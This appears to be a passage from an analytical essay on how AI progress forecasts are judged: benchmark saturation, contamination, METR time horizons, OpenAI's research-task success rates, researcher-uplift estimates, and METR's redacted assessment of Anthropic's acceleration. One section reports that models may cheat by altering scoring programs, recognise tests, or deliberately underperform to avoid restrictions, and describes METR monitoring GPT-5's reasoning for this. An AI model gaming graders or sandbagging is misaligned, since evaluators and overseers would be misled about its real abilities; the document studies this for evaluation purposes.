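The method also assumes that one underlying ability explains most scores and that a benchmark is equally difficult for all models of the same capability. The first assumption is a fair approximation, judging by Ruan and colleagues' results for base models. But if a developer trains a model mainly for the kinds of tasks in the index, its score will rise more than its ability at other work. A forecaster who correctly predicted the model's broader ability would then look too cautious.

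Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the interval for o1-mini, which is about five points wide, would span about a factor of two in horizon. That is narrower than METR's usual uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction, but the interval does not cover errors from the choice of benchmarks.

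### Saturated tests

An index can't recover information that its benchmarks no longer provide. In the ECI formula with α at 1, a rise from 50% to 51% on a benchmark adds 0.04 units of capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, over 17 times as much. On a 100-question test, each rise is one more correct answer, so near the top of the test, one lucky guess or one error in the answer key can look like a real difference between models.

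Saturation on an ordinary benchmark can hide how capable a model is. Suppose the last model scored 95%, and a forecaster correctly predicts that the new one will make a tenth as many mistakes. The new model should score 99.5%, but if 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, it will score about 97%. The forecaster will then look far too optimistic, while one who expected mistakes to fall by less than half will look right.

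METR's time horizons can err in the other direction. A percentage score can't exceed 100, but METR fits a curve that continues past the longest task in its suite, so a horizon close to that task's length can be much too high.

### Leaked questions and faulty tests

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions or answers during training, a problem known as contamination. It then scores higher than it would on new questions of equal difficulty, which makes forecasters look too cautious. A scoring program that rejects correct work has the opposite effect.

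SWE-bench Verified has both flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped supporting the benchmark, which it had helped to create, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the scoring tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model can really fix 80% of the bugs, but the scoring tests reject correct work on a tenth of those, so it scores 72%. If it has also memorised the accepted answers to another 8% of the problems, its score returns to 80% and looks accurate.

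This complicates one of the clearest results in the AI Digest survey, where the best score on SWE-bench Verified fell about seven points short of the median forecast. Faulty scoring tests, which reject correct work, may explain part of the shortfall, in which case respondents were less overoptimistic than they seemed. Contamination would have raised the score and hidden some of their overoptimism. We can't tell from the published scores which effect was larger. Later results above 95% are also hard to interpret, because a model that passes the faulty tests may have learned which answers they accept.

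Keeping tasks private reduces the risk of contamination, and about 85% of METR's suite is private. Opus 4.6's time horizon was 40% lower when measured on only those tasks, which could indicate contamination, but METR considers the model's high scores legitimate. METR traced almost all of the difference to RE-Bench, whose five tasks are public. Opus 4.6 completed one of them in every attempt, though Opus 4.5 had never completed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimization problems in general.

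Developers can benefit from knowing about a test's tasks without copying them. *How to game the METR plot* warns that public descriptions of the tasks could guide a company's choice of training data. A model trained on similar problems would do better on the test without having memorised anything, so checks for memorisation would miss the effect.

### Effort and spending

A poor scaffold or too little compute lowers a model's score, which makes forecasts look too optimistic. METR tries to limit this error by tuning its setup on practice tasks and checking afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. But there is often no natural point at which to stop adding compute.

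METR's "expenditure horizon" includes the budget in the measurement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, although it called this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

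The expenditure horizon is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement, with AI more cost-effective below it and people more cost-effective above it. The estimates for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. A tester would have found the best model more cost-effective than people at a budget of $2,000, but less cost-effective at $10,000. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

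Putting more effort into testing a model doesn't always make the comparison with a prediction fairer. If a forecaster predicted the model's score with basic tools and someone reports a score from an elaborate system with a large budget, the prediction will look too low even if it was exactly right for basic tools.

### Tests that change

Testers sometimes correct or replace a test after forecasters have made their predictions. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program contained an unintended penalty that made every curve a little too shallow and raised the estimated horizons of strong models. Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A forecaster who had predicted 12 hours on the uncorrected scale might therefore have seen a result of just under 10 hours and looked too optimistic only because METR fixed a mistake.

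A new set of tasks can also change the apparent rate of progress. When METR introduced the larger suite in January 2026, it added long tasks and, as *METR Time Horizons* notes, removed some flawed ones. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 10-fold to about 17-fold. A forecast that extended the old trend for a year would be about 40% too low when graded on the new one, even if the models had progressed exactly as expected. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

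Neither change was unreasonable, and keeping a known error would have been worse. Testers can separate the effect of a revision from real progress by running the old and new versions on the same models, as METR did here. They can't do this for a model that its developer has withdrawn, unless the old results are detailed enough to rescore.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A model can pass a test without doing the task, for example by altering the program that scores it. METR uses AI and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. If they miss a case of cheating, the score is too high. Counting every cheating run as a failure can make the score too low, since the model might have been able to complete the task honestly.

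Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. If a model expects that a high score on a dangerous task will lead to restrictions, it could fail on purpose, and anyone who had predicted the dangerous ability would look alarmist. If it expects a reward for high scores, it could work harder than it would for an ordinary user, or look for ways to trick the grader.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organisation checked GPT-5 for cheating and deliberate underperformance before its release. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating. Its findings also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to reveal whether the results might be misleading. These checks depend on the developer's cooperation and on written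 reasoning that reflects what the model is doing. Outsiders who see only the model's final answers have little chance of noticing deliberate failure, because it can produce the same score as a lack of ability.

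## Do test scores show what AI can do in real work?

A forecaster can predict a test score correctly and still be wrong about what the model will do in real work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing slightly under half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anyone who had predicted METR's 27-hour horizon would have been right about the test, but that number would have been roughly ten times too high for research at OpenAI.

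Testers can grade a task automatically only if it has clear instructions and a recognisable right answer, and tasks at work often have neither. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Its example is OpenAI's GDPval, even though hundreds of experts helped make that benchmark's tasks realistic.

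### What companies report about their own research

The most direct evidence comes from tasks that AI companies' researchers give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported how often such tasks succeeded from January to July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could shift the results in either direction. For example, if 50 tasks succeeded, 50 failed and 50 were unclear, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. A person had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

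OpenAI's 18 November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A prediction about "AI research" could therefore look right or wrong depending on the mix of tasks.

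Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes a similar chart for a single period. The report finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, but it does find that AI is automating some parts of the process while people remain involved.

### Naam's case against the forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% time horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

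Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons estimated from the ECI. The estimates are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long by the same standard. He says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Some of the 33-fold gap may come from error in the ECI-based estimate. At five index points per doubling, an error of ten points would change the estimate by a factor of four. A direct comparison gives a smaller gap, since METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Mythos Preview dates from the spring, so a comparison with the best models of October would probably show a larger gap than that.

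The two kinds of data may also define task length differently. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR estimated how long a task takes someone who knows the field but not the particular project, like a new hire or a remote contractor. Naam acknowledges this difference and reports estimates that an expert can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times are those of an expert insider, a 16-minute task might take a contractor up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about 3-fold, and the 12-fold gap would almost disappear.

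Naam replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold, so the difference between experts and contractors can't fully explain them. That is correct for his figures. Tenfold is also the top of the range, and if insiders are only three times faster, an 11-fold gap remains. Naam also credits the *AI 2027* forecasters with warning that times on benchmarks and in real work could differ significantly.

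Ambiguous requests are harder to correct for. A researcher may ask an agent to "find out why this run is unstable" without mentioning a change that a colleague made the day before. An agent that fails for this reason may still be capable of the work. But most jobs involve coping with incomplete instructions, so excluding every such failure would make the agent look more useful than it is. Counting every intervention as a failure would be too strict, since human employees ask questions too.

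### Whether the discrepancy is growing

The choice of an 80% success rate matters a great deal. Fitting the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for its tests to OpenAI's published rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives a rough estimate at both 50% and 80%.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2-fold |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
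| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% figure for October happens to match Naam's, but it is sensitive to small changes in the data because it is far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longest tasks instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would increase by only six minutes.

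METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies growth of about 3.9-fold over the same seven months. Real work therefore fell behind the test trend by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% success rate and 3 at the 80% rate. Naam appears to be right that the gap grew, but it grew much less at the 50% rate, which most headlines use.

Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give agents. OpenAI found that researchers gave agents higher-level and longer tasks as 2026 went on. This change can make success rates understate progress even among tasks of equal length, as a hypothetical example shows.

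| | Share of tasks that are easy | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| Later model | 30% | 95% | 45% | 60% |

The later model is better at both kinds of task, but its overall success rate is lower. The success rate can also rise without the models improving, if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and stop giving them the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned such changes may explain part of its reported improvement. The true trend could therefore be faster or slower than the published one.

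Older evidence suggests that the gap isn't widening. Todd, who founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that METR rated its 2025 test tasks by how "messy" they were. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the less messy ones. But none of the tasks was as messy as original research, and the models tested are now out of date.

Whether the gap is growing matters more to forecasters than its present size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's doubling rate, AI performance in real work would trail test performance by around 18 months. If the gap keeps growing, the delay will grow too, and forecasters can't predict performance in real work by applying a fixed delay to their test predictions.

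### Useful work beyond the 80% horizon

Researchers at OpenAI use agents heavily, although a 16-minute horizon may suggest that agents are of little use for longer tasks. In October, the median researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day at public prices, 62% more than in September. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

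An unreliable agent can be worth using if it saves time on average. Suppose a researcher needs 15 minutes to describe a three-hour task and check the result, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. The average saving is 0.46 × 180 − 15, or about 68 minutes per task. This assumes that the researcher can recognise a failure quickly. But TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

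Agents do worse when success is hard to recognise. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which a team based at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their main research questions. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing resources to answer them. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

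The agents had some promising ideas but quickly abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When their own AI reviewers found problems, they mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. They also stopped after spending less than half of their budget for AI use. The experiment covered only two cases, and the papers' reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. But it tests how well agents choose what to try next, which tasks with a fixed answer mostly don't test.

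### Whether AI makes people faster

An agent's success rate doesn't show how much time it saves its user. In early 2025, METR measured the time saved in a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers. It took 246 real tasks from their projects and decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each one. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it.

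The result gave strong reason not to trust people's impressions, though it no longer describes current tools. The programmers used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, which had time horizons of around an hour or less. METR researcher Thomas Kwa attributes part of the programmers' misjudgment to inexperience with AI.

METR later could not run such a trial again because programmers were reluctant to work without AI. Kwa takes their reluctance as a sign that the benefit had become large. In a later METR survey, a broad group of engineers and researchers reported that AI roughly doubled their output. If they overestimated the benefit by as much as the programmers in the trial did, the true figure would be about 1.4 times. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, but nobody can rule it out without a new trial.

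Predictions about productivity have therefore become harder to check as the tools have improved. A trial limited to people willing to give up AI would probably attract those who benefit least from it, so it would underestimate the productivity gain. Surveys can include people who won't work without AI, but they rely on those people's impressions of how much it helps.

### Anthropic's eightfold increase in code

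Companies can count code more easily than they can measure productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. (To merge code is to add it to the shared codebase.) Kwa asked what this implies about "researcher uplift", the factor by which AI increases a researcher's total output. The simplest version of his model is:

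U = M^β

U is the uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is about 2.8. The uplift is much smaller than the increase in code because thinking, planning experiments and communicating don't speed up in this model.

Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work. If it can't, researchers who code faster soon have enough code and shift time to other work. They would produce eight times the code only if AI made each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive. If code can replace other work easily, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold gain per hour is enough. The uplift was between about 2.75 and 3.07 in both cases. When Kwa assumed that AI helps less with code where mistakes are costly, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

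The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of the values that people he asks consider reasonable, but he is very unsure of it. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 with a β of 0.3 and 4.3 with a β of 0.7.

A line of code is also probably worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw a project's dependencies and reworking a whole statistical method for a single check.

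Even a correct figure for researcher uplift would overstate how much AI progress speeds up, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speedup from AI's help is roughly U^0.55, where U is the researcher uplift. In the simple formula with a β of 0.5, the effects add up quickly.

| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Overall speedup |
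|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Half of what remains also adds nothing to research | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Kwa thinks the last case is unlikely. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so longer code probably explains little of the later rise. His central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

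An uplift of 2.5 would be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress, since a doubling would require an uplift of about 3.5 by Greenblatt's formula. Predictions of an eightfold increase in code, a 2.5-fold uplift and a 1.7-fold speedup could all have been right, because these are different quantities. Anyone who treated them as the same quantity would have been badly wrong.

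### Measures that would narrow the disagreement

Better company records could replace several of these assumptions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the consequences, and stresses that no single measure is enough. Several bear directly on the disputes over Naam's and Kwa's figures.

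| Proposed measure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Whether reported gains are real |
| How researchers spend their time | How much of research is coding, which Kwa had to assume |
| Reviews of how well people caught errors in AI's work | How much apparently finished work was sound |
| How the company divides its computing power | How much progress may come from computing power instead of AI's help |
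| Number of researchers, and the share of spending that goes to capital | Whether computing is replacing human labour |
| Staff surveys | Where staff think AI helps most, including in safety research |

A company could help settle the dispute over task length by taking a random sample of the tasks it had given to agents and paying both its own researchers and outside contractors to do them. If the contractors took ten times as long as the researchers, most of Naam's 33-fold gap would come from a difference in how task length is defined. If they took only twice as long, most of the gap would remain. Repeating the exercise on the same tasks with each new model would also separate real improvement from changes in what researchers delegate.

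The most informative measures tend to be the hardest to collect. Chan and colleagues consider surveys and ordinary tests the easiest ways to compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities, and randomised trials much harder. Among the measures of oversight, reviews of past errors take the most effort. Some of the data are also commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for figures such as the division of computing power, and possibly publish only industry-wide totals.

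## What do developers know that outsiders do not?

Developers already have much of the information that GovAI's researchers would like them to report. Before a large training run, a developer has the results of its small runs and knows how much compute it plans to use, so it can predict the model's loss with a scaling law. During the run, it can compare that prediction with the actual loss. Once training ends, its staff test the model on private benchmarks and start using it in their own work, often weeks or months before anyone else can try it. Anthropic's staff also forecast how a future model will score.

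Developers also see what a model can do with a very large amount of compute. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. The difference matters for problems that a model solves only once in many attempts.

Even with inside information, developers can be surprised by their own models, as OpenAI's staff were when theirs began to solve open problems in mathematics. But outsiders have to judge forecasts by the models that companies release, and those can mislead them about how far AI has progressed and how fast.

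### The delay between training and release

Suppose a company's internal models improve by 2 points a month on a capability index. If the company always waits three months before releasing a model, its public models also improve by 2 points a month and stay 6 points behind. Outsiders then underestimate the level but get the rate right. If the wait grows from three months to six over the course of a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in those twelve months:

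public rate = internal rate × (1 − increase in delay / time elapsed)

1.5 = 2 × (1 − 3/12)

If the earlier rate was 1 point a month, the company is now progressing twice as fast, but its public models appear to be improving only 1.5 times as fast. A shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. If the wait fell from six months to three, the same internal progress would look like 2.5 points a month.

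Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks both dates on a chart of its staff's code output. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in July, August–September and September–October 2026 respectively. All three were still unreleased when METR described them on 5 November, at least three months after Model 2 finished training.

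These two delays start from different events, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic is waiting longer than it used to. But both are long enough to affect a forecast's grade. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks and almost 80% in three months.

Companies sometimes disclose that an internal model exists without giving outsiders a way to test it. For example, thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report refers to two such models.

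### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders got their best look at this kind of information between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff were equivalent to two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

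The team saw benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks, and records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become. It also saw figures for training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, along with staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. About 15 staff members gave interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews did not cover the most sensitive topics.

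METR also received Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics, so it could in principle measure the prediction gap itself once the model existed. Anyone else would need the same dated forecasts to do this.

The assessment asked whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might hold progress back. For the first question, the public version relies mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's private capability index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before:

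acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

Most of the METR staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it allows for problems that can't be found by fitting a curve to the scores.

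Some of those problems would make the estimate too high. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI may be improving fastest, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Acceleration here is the ratio of the new rate of progress to the old one, so a low starting rate inflates it. If a company goes from 10 points a year to 19, the ratio is 1.9, but had it started at a more normal 13, the ratio would be only about 1.5.

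Other problems would make the estimate too low. METR found signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and evidence that the AECI sometimes understates how much a model's real-world effects have grown.

The estimated speedup also depends on the method and on which models are compared. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its analysis, and the figure was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because other developers tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore good, but "twice as fast" is much less certain than it sounds.

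### Why progress sped up

METR is confident that training compute did not begin to grow faster, which rules out the simplest explanation for the present acceleration. It thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its rough estimate of AI's share as 80%. The measured rate of progress is 1.9 times the earlier rate. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

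Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and only slightly by working alone. The team saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

The case that AI was the main cause is weaker than the case that progress sped up. It depends partly on interviews and surveys, and METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One of these may be, as nostalgebraist suggests, that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reasoning training.

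METR found no sign that limits on ideas, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in this finding. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### What the unreleased models added

Before METR's report, people who followed only the released models had reason to doubt that any speedup in Anthropic's progress would last. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview was well above the old trend, but Claude Opus 4.7 was back on it.

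Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for Mythos Preview's results. One model's results could be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might just have caught up. It might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring progress forward without making later progress faster. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

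Todd proposed testing whether progress was accelerating by checking if the model's 80% time horizon reached about six hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. Someone who applied this sensible test to public data would have become more doubtful that progress was accelerating, but a few months later METR concluded from internal data that progress was accelerating.

An invented example shows why later models were needed to settle the question. If the old trend was 1 point a month, a score above that trend could reflect either a single jump of 5 points or a lasting change to 2 points a month.

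| Months since October 2025 | Gain on the old trend | Gain with a single jump of 5 points | Gain at double the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| 9 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 12 | 12 | 17 | 24 |

After six months the two explanations differ by 1 point, too little to detect when the uncertainty for a single model can span 5 points. After a year they differ by 7. Outsiders in autumn 2026 mostly had models from the earlier part of this period, while Anthropic had Models 2, 3 and 4. thezvi had always doubted the single-jump explanation but considered it defensible on the public models alone. With the internal models added, he thinks it no longer fits.

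### The estimates of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic said AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Later estimates were closer to a doubling, including two from system cards, the technical documents that developers publish about new models.

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Significant, but less than 2 |
| Anthropic's August risk report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above it |
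| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, 5 November | 1.9 |

thezvi and Infobae both trace the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to METR's use of newer, unreleased models. The earlier figure lies well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates don't show that progress sped up between them.

They also don't all measure the same thing. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic compared how fast its research was going with how fast it would have gone without AI. METR's 1.9 compares recent progress with earlier progress. Suppose good ideas are becoming harder to find, so that without AI the company would now progress at 0.8 times its old rate. If it actually progresses at 1.6 times the old rate, Anthropic's comparison gives 2 and METR's gives 1.6.

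The public and private versions of the August report also differed in how sure they sounded. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", though it had less confidence in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

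Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, and the company had reason to expect the true figure to be lower. But readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2. METR, which reviewed both versions, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Publishing the central estimate and its range would have revealed very little to competitors about how Anthropic does its research.

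### Who had expected less

Some well-informed outsiders had predicted a much smaller change. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of that range barely reaches the bottom of METR's.

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Research usually brings diminishing returns, and progress depends heavily on compute, so the team reasoned that a large speed-up would require a remarkable increase in something else. After seeing the internal data, most decided that this had probably happened, though they still disagreed among themselves.

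thezvi finds their surprise surprising. Employees of the leading companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating, and he thinks outsiders should have believed them. The report changed his own view only slightly. His argument has some force, since the employees turned out to be broadly right about the direction. But their statements rarely included a number that anyone could check, and the numbers they did give were far too high to take at face value.

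### The twelvefold gain that staff reported

In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence because, as Infobae explains, people had given them with little thought, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

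Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be as well off if it gave up AI entirely and each technical employee instead did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. For a twelvefold gain, each would have to do twelve hours of work in every hour. Redwood Research considered even the fourfold gain very unlikely for Mythos.

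Staff may have been answering a narrower question about how much AI sped up particular tasks. If AI builds a tool in one hour that would have taken a person twelve, that person may reasonably report a twelvefold gain on the task. But if nobody would have spent twelve hours building the tool, the company has gained much less than eleven hours of useful work.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check. A twelvefold uplift for every researcher would make overall progress about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), which is above even the threefold speed-up that METR said would not surprise it. For AI to make progress 1.7 times as fast, the uplift would have to be about 2.6, close to the central estimate of 2.5 that Kwa (2026) derived from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced in the second quarter. The two uplift estimates rest on rough assumptions and cover different months, so their agreement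 is only mildly reassuring.

The polls may still show change over time. If staff exaggerate by the same factor each time, a rise from sixfold to twelvefold means the real benefit doubled. But nobody knows whether the exaggeration is constant, and the people who get the newest model first may be the most enthusiastic about it.

### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether important findings depended on it. Important findings did depend on it. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the information removed.

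METR's summary is harder to trust because much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it. Another analyst might weigh the same evidence differently, but outsiders don't have access to it. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for questions this important.

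METR reports that Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He added that publishing them could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though the company was still weighing the arguments.

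The roadmap argument is strongest for details of research methods. A list of the changes that made training more efficient could help a competitor directly. The argument is weaker for results such as an index score or a forecast of one, which reveal a company's progress but little about its methods. A score could still encourage competitors to hurry if it showed they were falling behind.

thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks they were an acceptable price for getting the report at all. He supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators read the full version without publishing it.

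Anthropic has also agreed to different terms for a separate project, which gives six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions in that project, and that METR may publicly question those redactions.

The size of the speed-up also matters because Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who credits the assessment to her colleagues, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. On 5 November McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

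Outsiders can't recalculate METR's 1.9 from the loss curve and AECI scores that Kaplan published later that autumn. They would need the scores and training dates of the unreleased models.

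## What have developers predicted in public, and how did it turn out?

Developers have made few dated predictions about their models in public, and most of those are vague enough to argue over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code, but even at Anthropic this happened about a year later than he expected. OpenAI reports that it built an automated research intern on time, but it used its own definition of one. Its expectation of "very small discoveries" in 2026 was far too modest. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" is still open, but progress is well behind the schedule that would probably be needed for it to come true.

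| Prediction | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI will emerge | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | False for all code, about a year late for Anthropic's own |
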